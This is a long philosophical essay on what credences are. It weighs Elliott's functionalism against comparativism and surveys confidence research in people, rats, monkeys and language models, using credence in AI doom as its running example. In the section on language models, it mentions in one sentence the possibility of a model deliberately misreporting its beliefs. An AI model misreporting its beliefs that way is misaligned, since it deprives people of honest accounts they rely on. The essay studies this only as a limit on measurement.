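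This answers Eriksson and Hájek's claim that a conceivable monk would refute every account that ties credences to preferences. The second robot prefers the bet given these desires, but the method also requires that no other desires would make its preferences as a whole match the first robot's. Elliott says that none would, though he gives no general proof because he hasn't settled on one theory of choice.

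It is also unclear whether human brains resemble Robo's. If belief and desire depend on the same neurons, there may be no way to change one without changing the other. Wishful thinking is a practical problem too, since strengthening Ana's desire for humanity to survive might lower her credence that it won't.

### Malfunctions and other effects

Robo works exactly as its designers intended, but people don't, so Elliott makes three adjustments. The first is that a human state only has to come close enough to the role the theory describes.

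Second, if someone's mind is malfunctioning, what matters is what the state would do in a typical, well-functioning person. An example from Meacham and Weisberg shows why this is useful. Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem applied to his preferences would give him his old credences. On Elliott's account he has Moriarty's, because his new states would normally produce Moriarty's choices. (This inherits a problem from Lewis's similar idea, since a state's usual role can be a strange guide to what it represents in an unusual head.)

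The third adjustment concerns Christensen's point that credences affect fear, performance and much else besides choice. Elliott accepts that these effects belong in the definition, but gives them less weight. In his toy model a state of belief has three roles, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. To count as that belief, a state must fill roles with a total weight of at least 4, and do at least as well as any other state. The two lesser roles together total only 3, as does the first alone, so a state must fill the first role and at least one of the others.

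Elliott gives the most weight to the connection between credences and preferences. He thinks a state could be a credence even if it had nothing to do with the placebo effect, but not if it lacked this connection to preferences. He ranks the connection with preferences above the one with evidence. If a child has every reason to think there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there is one, we conclude that the child believes in the werewolf.

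That example is less clear than it seems. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. We don't conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous. Similarly, the child may have a fairly low credence in werewolves but a fear that affects behaviour directly.

Elliott's other, better reason is that an account of credence should explain why it makes sense to put numbers on it and to say that one person is more confident than another. Ramsey's betting formula accounts for both by turning a person's preferences into a fraction that we can compare with someone else's, whereas fear and the placebo effect provide no such scale.

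### Paying to reduce the risk of doom

A precaution against doom, which can separate Ana from Ben without any winnings, also shows the role at work. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of doom, and that avoiding doom is worth 1,000,000 units to both Ana and Ben. To someone with credence p in doom, the measure is worth

p/2 × 1,000,000.

Ana should therefore give up as much as 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 units for it, and Ben 0.0005 × 1,000,000 = 500.

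Ana's sacrifice of 50,000 units, like any such sacrifice, shows only the product of her credence and the loss she wants to avoid. A woman called Cleo, who has Ben's credence of 0.001 but values avoiding doom at 100,000,000 units, would sacrifice the same amount.

Elliott's method distinguishes Ana from Cleo by changing their desires but not their beliefs. If Cleo came to value avoiding doom at 1,000,000 units, she would pay only 500, while Ana would still pay 50,000. People can't change their desires like this, but they sometimes act on someone else's. Suppose a ministry values avoiding doom at 10,000,000 units and asks Ana, Ben and Cleo how much to spend on the measure. If they put their own values aside, Ana will recommend up to 500,000 units, and Ben and Cleo up to 5,000 each.

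This still assumes that the observer knows how much the desires are worth on each setting. For Robo, that means assuming a pear is worth the same whether or not it rains. If Robo's desires could be stronger in some events than in others, Savage's rescaling problem would return. An observer could read every setting of "bel" as giving odds of doom 111 times lower than Elliott would, and every setting of "des" as caring 111 times as much about whatever happens if doom comes. The two changes cancel out in every choice that doesn't affect the risk of doom. On this reading, Ana's odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 999, which are Ben's actual odds, and Ben's become 1 to 110,889. Her odds are still 111 times his, so the observer can tell from their choices that their beliefs differ, but not what either person's odds are.

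The response to evidence can help here. Suppose people learned that doom would come if someone drew one of 10 marked balls from an urn of 100. A person who responds sensibly to evidence would then give doom odds of 1 to 9. If the news puts her in the same state towards doom as Ana, then on the rescaled reading her credence is 0.001, even though she knows the chance is 10 percent. Such a state would track the truth very badly. This favours Rabinowicz and Eriksson's proposal, in which both roles matter, and suggests that Elliott gives evidence too little weight.

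### Language models as a test

Researchers can run experiments on large language models that nobody could run on Ana. They can give a model different payoffs for the same case, restart it so that it has no memory of its earlier answer, and sometimes alter its internal states.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways of measuring a language model's credence that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, or ask it 100 times who directed the film and count how often it answers "David Fincher". They can also ask whether the claim is true or false and look up the probability the model gives to "True" as its next word. Keeling and Street think it is plausible, but not established, that models have credences. Even if they do, these methods may fail to measure them.

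The methods can also give different results. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found a persistent gap between the confidence that models express in words and the confidence implied by their output probabilities. The stated confidence was less reliable and more often too high. A functionalist would ask which of these numbers, if any, corresponds to a state that guides what the model does.

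In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. In all four models they analysed, including GPT-4o, confidence measured in the first round predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. Stated confidence and output probabilities each contributed separately to this prediction, although stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

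In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones, then added or subtracted it while the model worked. The model declined 66.5 percent of questions when they lowered its confidence the most and 7.0 percent when they raised it the most. This looks like adjusting the credences in Robo's "bel" compartment. However, Kumaran and colleagues had defined "confident" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the pattern may have included an inclination to answer as well as a belief that the answer was right.

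Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closer to Elliott's method of varying desires. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, a model answered 16 separate questions, three about probability and 13 requiring a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be asked to act if the probability was above one third, to decide whether to act given that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept or decline a bet that would gain two points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. Anyone who maximises expected points should make the same choice in all three.

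Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked pairs of these answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. These models responded in nearly the same way to all three wordings, whereas weaker ones often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. If so many choices depend on one number that also matches what the model states, there is a good case that something in the model fills the action-guiding part of the role.

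Models' stated probabilities don't perfectly match their choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contained all the information the model was using, the diagnosis should add nothing about whether the patient was ill. But it did add information for all four model versions on all four medical tasks. Using the diagnosis as well reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and about 5 percent for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Under Elliott's weighting, the choice counts for more than the statement when the two diverge like this, so the credence would be the one that guided the diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues caution that even a perfect match would not rule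 out a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs.

None of these experiments covered AI catastrophe. Kauk's survey of models did, but a single answer shows little about what state, if any, produced it. To test whether a model's "10 percent" plays the same causal role as Ana's, someone could put the ministry's question to the model several times, varying the value of avoiding doom. If the figure guides the model's choices as Ana's credence guides hers, the most the model recommends spending should always be about 5 percent of that value.

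## Whether comparisons are enough (2011 to 2026)

Functionalists explain Ana's credence of 0.1 by what produces it and what it leads her to do. Comparativists think they can explain it by her comparisons of confidence alone. The theorems of Scott, Suppes and Zanotti give conditions under which exactly one probability function fits such comparisons, but they don't show that a credence consists only of such comparisons.

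In 2011, Meacham and Weisberg raised two doubts about whether comparisons are enough. Comparisons only put propositions in order, so it is unclear how they could make someone twice as confident of one thing as of another. Each person's comparisons also rank propositions only for that person, so it is unclear how they could make Ana more confident of doom than Ben is. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson has tried to answer both doubts, and Elliott has argued that his answers fail.

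### Five times as confident

Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, argues that comparative beliefs are primitive and psychologically real, and that numerical degrees of belief are not. Probabilism is then fundamentally a rule about comparisons. If a man's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain add up to only 0.8, on this view the fault must lie in his comparisons rather than in the numbers themselves. For example, he may judge rain to be as likely as drawing one of 60 balls out of 100, but no rain to be as likely as drawing one of 20 instead of one of 40.

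If the numbers only represent comparisons, some of their features may not represent anything. Stefánsson treats a feature as real if every acceptable numerical model of the comparisons shares it. For example, an afternoon at 30°C is hotter than an evening at 15°C on any temperature scale, but it is "twice as hot" in Celsius and not in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 86 and 59 degrees.

Ratios of confidence may seem to fail this test. In Elliott's example, Sally is about to roll a die. Her probabilities are 5/6 for rolling 2 or more and 1/6 for rolling a 1, so she seems to be five times as confident of the first as of the second. But squaring all her probabilities would make the ratio 25 to 1 while keeping every proposition in the same order.

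Although Elliott criticizes comparativism, he thinks this objection proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that no plank is five times as long as a brick. We could measure lengths with numbers that multiply, instead of adding up, when we lay objects end to end. If a brick had the number 2, a row of five bricks would have the number 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The plank would still be five times as long as a brick, because that only means it is as long as five bricks in a row.

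Comparativists can explain ratios of confidence in the same way, because joining incompatible propositions with "or" corresponds to laying bricks end to end. Sally is equally confident of rolling each number from 1 to 6. "2 or more" joins five of these propositions, so she is five times as confident of it as of rolling a 1. *On the ratio challenge for Comparativism* (Stefánsson 2017) defends an answer of this kind, while still treating the numbers as a useful fiction. Stefánsson also corrected his earlier paper, which had accepted scales like Zynda's that run from 1 to 10. Such a scale changes the ratios, so it misrepresents Sally if her ratios are real.

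### Minds with too few equal parts

The method needs enough equally credible propositions to join together. Elliott imagines Sally, who is almost omniscient and has narrowed down the way the world might be to two possibilities. She is much more confident of one than of the other, while her friend Bob is only slightly more confident of it. Their comparisons are identical, and neither has any equally credible propositions to join. Comparativists could say that the difference between them only seems real, in the way that 30°C only seems twice as hot as 15°C.

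Elliott replies that such differences can affect what people choose. Suppose two vets, Ruth and Omar, each think that a dog is limping because of a sprain, a thorn or an infection. They have time for only one treatment. Searching the paw gains 2 units if there is a thorn, an antibiotic gains 5 units if there is an infection, and neither helps otherwise. The probabilities below come from *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a recent manuscript on Elliott's website.

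| | Sprain | Thorn | Infection | Value of searching | Value of antibiotic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 2 × 2/6 = 0.67 | 5 × 1/6 = 0.83 |
| Omar | 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 2 × 3/8 = 0.75 | 5 × 1/8 = 0.63 |

Ruth and Omar rank all the propositions about the limp in the same order. For instance, both are more confident of a thorn than of an infection, and as confident of a sprain as of "thorn or infection". But Ruth is twice as confident of a thorn as of an infection, while Omar is three times as confident. Searching the paw is better than giving the antibiotic only for someone who is more than two and a half times as confident, so Ruth should give the antibiotic and Omar should search.

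The manuscript's main theorem shows how preferences can supply the missing ratios. Simplified, the method is as follows:

1. Find a proposition that the person thinks as likely as not. For both vets, "sprain" will do.
2. Use gambles on that proposition to find prizes whose values are evenly spaced, as Ramsey did with his coin.
3. Find the exchange rate between two other propositions. Ruth is indifferent between 1 unit if there is a thorn and 2 units if there is an infection, so she is twice as confident of a thorn. Omar would need 3 units if there is an infection.

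If the exchange rates are consistent and the person's preferences and comparisons meet some further conditions, exactly one probability function fits both. The ratios don't depend on using probabilities as the scale. Any other numbers for confidence have the same ratios if they fit the same preferences when multiplied by utilities and added up.

Savage's theorem can't show this, because his postulates hold only for people whose comparisons determine a unique probability function. The new theorem also covers people like Ruth and Omar, whose comparisons don't determine one. Its conditions are demanding, but the manuscript's argument requires only one possible case in which preferences determine ratios that comparisons don't. The manuscript doesn't present the conditions as rules of rationality or as descriptions of real people.

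Comparativists could add comparisons made under a supposition. Ruth's credence in a thorn, supposing there is no sprain, is 2/3, the same as her unconditional credence that there is no thorn. Omar's credences are 3/4 and 5/8, so this comparison separates him from Ruth. But Omar agrees on every comparison of this kind with a third vet, Lena, whose probabilities are 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10. Lena is four times as confident of a thorn as of an infection, while Omar is three times as confident. If the antibiotic gained 7 units instead of 5, Omar would give it and Lena would still search the paw.

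A better reply is that real vets have opinions about more than one dog. If Ruth and Omar also think about a fair die, Ruth will be as confident of a thorn as she is that the die will land on 1 or 2. Omar will be more confident of a thorn than of a 1 or 2, since 3/8 is more than 1/3. Their comparisons matched only because the example left out nearly everything else they think about.

The manuscript replies that comparativists must show that people always have enough of these extra comparisons, and must give an independent reason to believe in them, since exchange rates already explain the ratios. It compares confidence to density. Two identical bricks laid end to end are twice as long as one but no denser, so we have to explain "twice as dense" by density's relation to mass and volume rather than by putting objects together. Confidence might likewise get its ratios from its relation to utility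 and preference.

An independent reason is easy to find in ordinary cases, because most people already have opinions about coins, dice and cards. A mind without them is about as unusual as the Zen monk's, but a definition of credence should cover unusual minds too. Comparativists could borrow Elliott's treatment of the monk and ask which comparisons a person would make if she considered a die and her other opinions stayed the same. But they would be relying on comparisons she doesn't actually make, and would have to say which of her opinions stay the same.

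*How to Read a Representor* (Elliott, 2025) continued the dispute. A representor is a set of probability functions that represents imprecise credences, like the committee that represented Ana's. On a comparativist reading, the set represents only the comparisons on which all its members agree. A committee of Ruth alone agrees on exactly the same comparisons as a committee of Ruth and Omar, so this reading treats the two as the same state of mind, even though the first makes a thorn exactly twice as likely as an infection and the second leaves the ratio open. Elliott argues that both this reading and one that treats the set as a sign of vagueness have important limitations, and proposes a functional interpretation instead.

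### Sceptics and people who make mistakes

A person can have plenty of equal propositions and still cause trouble for comparativists. Elliott describes a sceptic who thinks nobody should be fully certain of anything, even that it will either rain or not rain. If p is the probability function that fits her comparisons, her actual degree of belief in each proposition is

0.98 × p + 0.01.

She therefore believes "rain or no rain" to degree 0.99 and its negation to degree 0.01. If she is offered a gamble that pays $100 if "rain or no rain" is true and costs her $1,000 if its negation is true, she would rather have $90 in cash. She expects the gamble to earn her only 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 dollars. Comparativists can't explain her choice by her doubts, because she ranks everything in the same order as someone who has no doubts. They have to say that she is certain of "rain or no rain"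 and is choosing badly.

An urn wouldn't reveal her doubts either, since she is more confident of drawing any particular ball than of a contradiction. The underlying problem is that comparativists assume a person completely believes whatever she is most confident of. That may be true of nearly everyone, but it doesn't follow from the order of her opinions.

Real people also make comparisons that no probability function fits. In a well-known experiment, many people judge it more likely that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. If their confidence that she is a bank teller were the sum of their confidence that she is a feminist bank teller and their confidence that she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the last of these would have to be less than zero. Yet people who make this mistake can still be much more confident of one thing than of another.

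Comparativists could use the consistent ranking that comes closest to the person's own. Elliott objects that this would misdescribe the person. Suppose an accounting error leaves Sally as confident of winning with 100 lottery tickets as with 101, though she thinks all the tickets are equally likely to win. A probability function that gives each ticket the same nonzero chance implies that she would rather have 101 tickets, but she has no preference.

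Elliott, in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, therefore asks how much consistency comparativists need. He develops Ramsey's 1929 remark about believing something to degree 2/3. Suppose a person considers m propositions equally likely and is certain that exactly one of them is true. If she is as confident of something as she is that the true one is among a given n of them, she believes it to degree n/m. The same step can then divide that proposition into smaller equal parts. The main requirement is that these values match the order of her opinions and that no proposition gets two different values.

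This is much weaker than Scott's condition. If Ana matches doom with 10 balls out of 100 and no doom with 80, the Ramseyan version can give her credences of 0.1 and 0.8, which are irrational but definite. It can also allow for some mistakes about Linda. If someone matches "bank teller" with 10 balls and "feminist bank teller" with 20, he is twice as confident of the second.

But suppose he is also as confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller as that she is a bank teller who isn't a feminist. He believes to degree 0.1 that she is a bank teller, so he should believe each of these to degree 0.05. Yet he has already matched one of them with 20 balls, which makes it 0.2. Elliott proves that, given some minimal assumptions, comparativists can't keep the analogy with length if they drop the requirement that this man violates. Elliott stresses that his results are not a defence of comparativism.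 They help comparativists with many ordinary errors, but other errors will leave a person with no definite ratios between degrees of belief.

### A hundred times as confident as Ben

Even if Ana and Ben are perfectly consistent, we still need a way to compare her confidence with his. Stefánsson's proposal is to assume that any two rational people are equally confident of whatever they each fully believe, and equally confident of whatever they each believe least. We can then compare how far Ana is from being certain of doom with how far Ben is.

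Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, objects that the comparativist account depends almost entirely on this assumption. He offers a parody in which someone assumes that the universe has as much mass as it has volume. An object with a tenth of the universe's mass would then have "as much mass" as an object with a tenth of the universe's volume has volume. Nobody would accept this as a way of comparing mass with volume, so comparativists need to explain why certainty is different.

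Those who think comparisons are enough might say that certainty plays the same role in everyone. If Ana and Ben are both certain that a ticket will win, each will value it as highly as the prize. Elliott accepts this but points out that other degrees of belief also play the same role in everyone. Anyone who is halfway to certainty, for example, will value the ticket halfway between winning and losing. If sharing a role is enough to make Ana's certainty equal to Ben's, it is also enough to make her 10 percent confidence equal to his, and we no longer need to look at either person's order of confidence.

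Elliott concludes that confidence is a dimensionless quantity, a ratio whose units cancel. The refractive index of water, for instance, is 1.33 because light travels 1.33 times as fast in a vacuum as in water, whether we measure its speed in miles or metres per second. Ramsey's betting formula similarly divides one difference in utility by another. The result doesn't depend on the zero or unit chosen for utility, so we can compare Ana's credence with Ben's without knowing which of them cares more about the prize. Elliott also notes that people state confidence in percentages and have no unit for it like the metre or the kilogram.

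Comparativists have a good answer to this, because they can make confidence dimensionless too. Ana's own comparisons place doom somewhere between a contradiction and a certainty, and her credence in doom could be its share of the distance from one to the other. An anonymous referee made a similar suggestion to Elliott, who replied that this share is a new quantity, not confidence itself, and that mass and volume could be made dimensionless in the same way. But comparing shares often makes sense. A country can have a larger share of the world's population than of the world's land, even though nobody can compare people with square kilometres. The phrase "10 percent confident" also sounds very much like a share of certainty.

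If Ana and Ben compare only claims about doom, they rank them the same way, so "a hundred times as confident as Ben" still has no meaning. Comparing doom with draws from an urn of 10,000 balls gives the phrase a meaning. If Ana is as confident of doom as she is of drawing one of 1,000 marked balls, and Ben is as confident of it as he is of drawing one of 10, her share of certainty is 100 times his. They can use different urns, as long as each thinks that every ball in their own urn is equally likely to be drawn. If their comparisons only place Ana's share between 0.09 and 0.11 and Ben's between 0.0009 and 0.0011, she is between about 82 and 122 times as confident.

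These ratios also assume that neither of them is a sceptic of the kind Elliott describes. If both were, Ana's degree of belief in doom would be 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.108, and Ben's would be 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01098. Each would still match doom with the same number of balls, but she would be only about 10 times as confident as he is. Nothing suggests that either of them doubts logic in this way, but we couldn't tell from their comparisons if they did.

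For extinction, though, the urn has an advantage over exchange rates. If nothing Ana could win would matter to her after extinction, she has no exchange rate between extinction and survival. She would care no more about a ticket on extinction than about one on a contradiction, although she is more confident of extinction. Elliott's theorem requires preferences between tickets to follow the order of confidence, so it doesn't apply to her tickets on extinction. Elliott could still appeal to what she would choose if her desires were different, but comparativists need only her opinion about the balls.

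## Feelings of confidence and introspection (2007 to the present)

If someone asks Ana whether doom is likelier than drawing one of nine marked balls, she has to find out what she thinks. She might do this by noticing how confident she feels. People who connect credences with feelings may be making any of these claims:

- A credence is a feeling. Ana's credence of 0.1 in doom is a feeling of confidence with a certain intensity, and Ben's is a much weaker one.
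- A feeling signals a credence. The credence is some other state, but it produces a feeling that shows Ana roughly how strong it is, as hunger is a sign that her body needs food.
- People can report their credences without any such feeling. Ana can say how likely she thinks doom is, much as she can say where she lives.

The claim that a credence is a feeling is the hardest to defend. Ramsey objected that people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Ana also keeps her credence while asleep or buying shoes, when she has no feelings about AI. A defender could say that her credence is the feeling she would have if she considered the question. But considering it might change her mind, so this definition risks the conditional fallacy.

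The feelings also seem to have the wrong structure. Ana has credence 0.1 in doom and 0.9 in safety, so she should feel nine times as confident of safety as of doom. When she thinks about AI, her strongest feeling is probably dread of the less likely outcome. Dread isn't confidence, but it is hard to find two feelings of confidence alongside it, one nine times as strong as the other.

It is more plausible that feelings signal credences. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied confidence in the laboratory, often using bets.

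### Betting on one's own answers

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey used bets to test whether people are aware of what they know. In their method, described in Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, a person answers a question and then bets a small or large sum that the answer is correct. She wins the sum if she was right and loses it if wrong, so she maximises her expected winnings by betting high whenever she thinks she is more likely right than wrong. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) adds that bets avoid words like "confident", which people understand differently.

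One participant, whom researchers call G.Y., had blindsight. A car accident had damaged the parts of his brain that process vision, and he insisted he was only guessing about patterns in the blind part of his visual field. Yet in 70 percent of trials he correctly judged whether a faint pattern was there, when guessing would give 50 percent. He bet high on only 48 percent of his correct answers. When he could consciously see the pattern, he bet high, as most people would.

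In another experiment, people studied strings of letters that followed a hidden rule, then judged whether new strings followed it too. They were right 81 percent of the time, but they bet high after only 45 percent of their right answers and 32 percent of their wrong ones. Persaud also describes a study by Ted Ruffman and colleagues in which three-year-olds predicted where a character in a story would go. The children looked towards the right place while naming the wrong one, and tended to bet heavily on the place they had named.

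These results suggest that information can guide an answer, or a glance, without making a person confident. But people may also bet low because they dislike losing. Suppose a loss counts L times as much with someone as a gain of the same size, and her credence that she answered correctly is p. The larger bet is better for her only if p is greater than L × (1 − p), which means that

p > L / (1 + L).

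If losses and gains count equally, she needs a credence above 0.5. If losses count twice as much, she needs one above 2/3.

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, tested this with 13 people. Participants briefly saw four-letter strings obscured by other marks, decided whether each was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum on their answer. The larger sum was £1, £2, £5 or £10 in different parts of the experiment. The stakes did not affect how well people recognised the words, but as the larger sum rose, they chose it less often after right answers. For the strings that were hardest to see, their bets also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A measure of this ability fell from 0.91 when the larger bet was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10.

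The model that best fitted their choices included loss aversion, with an average strength of 2.74. If a loss always counted 2.74 times as much as an equal gain, a person would need a credence above 2.74/3.74, or about 0.73, to bet high. In the model, losses also grow in importance faster than gains as the stakes rise, which makes people even less willing to bet high.

This makes G.Y.'s bets hard to interpret. If he disliked losses as much as Fleming and Dolan's average participant, he might have bet low even if he had known he was right 70 percent of the time. The letter strings are harder to explain this way, because 81 percent is above the threshold. Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth, whose work Persaud reports, found that people who disliked risk bet less in such a task but did not state lower confidence. They then removed the possibility of loss by letting people bet either on their own answer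 or on a random process. Dislike of risk no longer seemed to affect the results. When people chose the random process, their answers about the strings were still better than chance, so dislike of losses can't be the whole explanation.

Dienes and Seth's method resembles comparing the likelihood of extinction with that of a draw of balls, except that it offers prizes. It would work poorly for extinction because Ana would prefer to bet on the random process no matter how likely she thought extinction was.

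Asking people about their confidence can change it too. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had participants draw cards from four decks, two of which made money overall. People soon favoured the good decks, but they usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before betting heavily. When the researchers asked them after every ten cards what they knew about the game, this delay disappeared. The questions seem to have made people more aware of what they knew, so introspection can interfere with a credence much as the offer of a bet can.

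### Confidence in rats and monkeys

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, found that rats estimate their confidence in their own decisions, which researchers had suggested requires conscious awareness. They trained rats to sort smells into two categories, including difficult smells close to the boundary. When the reward was delayed, the rats were more willing to wait for it after decisions where a model of the task predicted higher confidence. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, also fired at rates that closely matched such models. Kepecs and colleagues concluded that brains can estimate confidence with fairly simple operations, though their results don't show whether the rats felt anything.

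Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision*, gave two monkeys a choice very close to a bet. The monkeys watched moving dots for less than a second and reported the overall direction by moving their eyes. They got a drink for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. On half the trials, at least half a second after the dots vanished, a third option appeared that guaranteed a drink about 80 percent as large. A monkey that cared only about the expected amount of liquid would take the safe drink whenever its credence that it was right fell below about 0.8.

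The monkeys took the safe drink more often when the dots' motion was weak or brief, which they could have done just by learning to avoid difficult displays. But when they were offered the safe drink and turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials of the same difficulty where it wasn't offered. They showed the same pattern when Kiani and Shadlen repeated exactly the same dots, so something besides the display must have influenced their choices.

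Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. Each neuron fired faster when the monkey was going to choose one direction and more slowly when it was going to choose the other. When the rate was in between, the monkey was more likely to take the safe drink. This pattern was present before the safe option appeared, so the offer can't have produced the uncertainty. In a University of Washington news release, the researchers said that even a yes-or-no choice "leaves in its wake a quantity that represents a degree of belief".

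Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, also found that, shortly before monkeys reported a direction, the activity of some neurons in the same brain area carried information about whether the answer would be right. They showed that this information could produce the patterns of confidence seen in people.

The animal experiments support functionalism better than any claim about feelings. They found graded inner states that respond to evidence and help guide action, as a credence should. In the monkeys, such a state existed even before any safe option was on offer. But the animals never reported their confidence. In *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, Li and Ma (2020) warn against directly comparing the animals' behaviour with what people report.

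### What people report when they report confidence

According to the leading theory of confidence reports, a person's stated confidence in a decision reflects the probability, given her evidence, that the decision is right. Li and Ma tested this by giving people three options instead of the usual two. Participants saw three clusters of coloured dots and were asked to imagine the dots as people in coloured shirts seen from above. They decided which group a single black dot belonged to, then rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident".

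Suppose the probabilities of the three groups are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in one case, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 in another. The best answer has a probability of 0.50 in both cases, but it leads the next-best by 0.05 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Li and Ma found that the size of this lead explained people's confidence ratings better than the probability of being right. The result held in all three experiments (with 13, 11 and 11 participants), including one in which people learned the right answer after each trial.

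The model that fitted best assumes that people work out a probability for each group, with some error, and then use these probabilities to rate their confidence, so the results don't show that people lack probabilistic credences. Li and Ma suggest that the ratings may express how sure people are of having chosen the best option. "How confident are you?" is therefore a poor way to ask for a credence. If Ana answered "not very" when asked this about doom, she might mean that doom is unlikely, or that she doesn't trust her figure of 10 percent.

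Other experiments differ in their results on how closely confidence reports follow probabilities. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2015), people's reports mostly matched the probability of being right if they decided first and rated their confidence afterwards. When they did both at once, a simpler rule explained the reports better for about half of the people. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people took account of how unclear an image was, but that simple rules described their reports better than exact probabilities did.

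Recent results are just as mixed. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed data from 176 people who had judged the average colour of eight shapes. When rating their confidence, people gave too much weight to shapes that counted against their answer. But in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025), people's confidence about where a sound came from resembled that of computer models that estimated the probability of being right. Overall, confidence reports carry information about probabilities, but people don't seem to use one formula for every task.

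The consequences of a mistake can also distort confidence reports. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues asked people whether lines were longer or shorter than a standard line and whether their confidence was high or low. Sometimes people instead reproduced the line's length with a mouse, which showed how long it had looked. In one version, people lost five points for wrongly answering "long" and one point for wrongly answering "short", or the other way round. In another version, one answer was right three times as often as the other. Both changes affected confidence reports without a matching change in how long the lines looked.

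Only the effect of the penalties is a problem for measuring credences. If long lines are three times as common as short ones, people should be more confident that an unclear line is long, but a penalty is no evidence about a line's length. Similarly, if Ana thinks that underestimating the danger of AI is much worse than overestimating it, she might give a higher number than her credence without meaning to mislead anyone.

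Nearly all of these experiments concern quick judgements about things people have just seen, heard or smelled. The researchers know the right answers, so they can compare hundreds of one person's confidence reports with how often that person was right. Nobody can do this for Ana's credence in doom. She also had to weigh arguments about future technology, and doing that may depend on quite different brain processes from judging dots.

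Some recent studies go beyond perceptual judgements. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025), 128 people rated their confidence in choices that depended on their own preferences as well as in judgements about images. In *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026), people predicted which candidate would win individual states in the 2020 US presidential election, and said whether their confidence was high or low. Predicting an election is closer to predicting doom than judging dots is, but people can learn from past elections and the result soon shows who was right.

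### Knowing a credence without feeling it

Dogramaci accepts Ramsey's point about feelings but denies that it rules out introspection. People might have an inner mechanism that detects their credences directly, or having a credence might partly consist in being disposed to know about it. Dogramaci prefers two other theories, which explain self-knowledge through what people say and think about the world.

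The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others, though their inner speech gives them some extra evidence. If Ana catches herself thinking "There probably won't be a catastrophe", this is evidence that she has a high credence that there won't be one. Carruthers warns that inner speech, like ordinary speech, can be an unreliable guide to what someone thinks.

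The other theory comes from a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans. When someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world affairs, not by examining your mind. In the same way, Ana could find out how confident she is of doom by asking herself how likely doom is.

Dogramaci combines both theories with credal expressivism, the view that words like "probably" express a speaker's credence without describing it. Someone who says "It will probably rain" expresses a high credence but is talking about rain, just as someone who says "Birds fly" expresses a belief but is talking about birds. She can then conclude that her credence in rain is high.

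This can also reveal numerical relations between credences. Suppose a man thinks that rolling a 2 is a third as likely as rolling an even number, and thinks the same of rolling a 4 and of rolling a 6. His credences in the three results then add up to his credence in an even number, as probabilism requires, and he can discover this without measuring a feeling. The method works best when the possibilities divide into neat parts. Dogramaci leaves open how someone could tell that her credence that one of two teams will win equals the sum of her credences in each team's winning.

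Tang argues in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs* that asking how likely something is doesn't always reveal how confident a person is. Amy, for instance, has credence 0.5 that her package has arrived, but she knows that the objective chance is either 0 or 1, so asking about that chance wouldn't reveal her credence.

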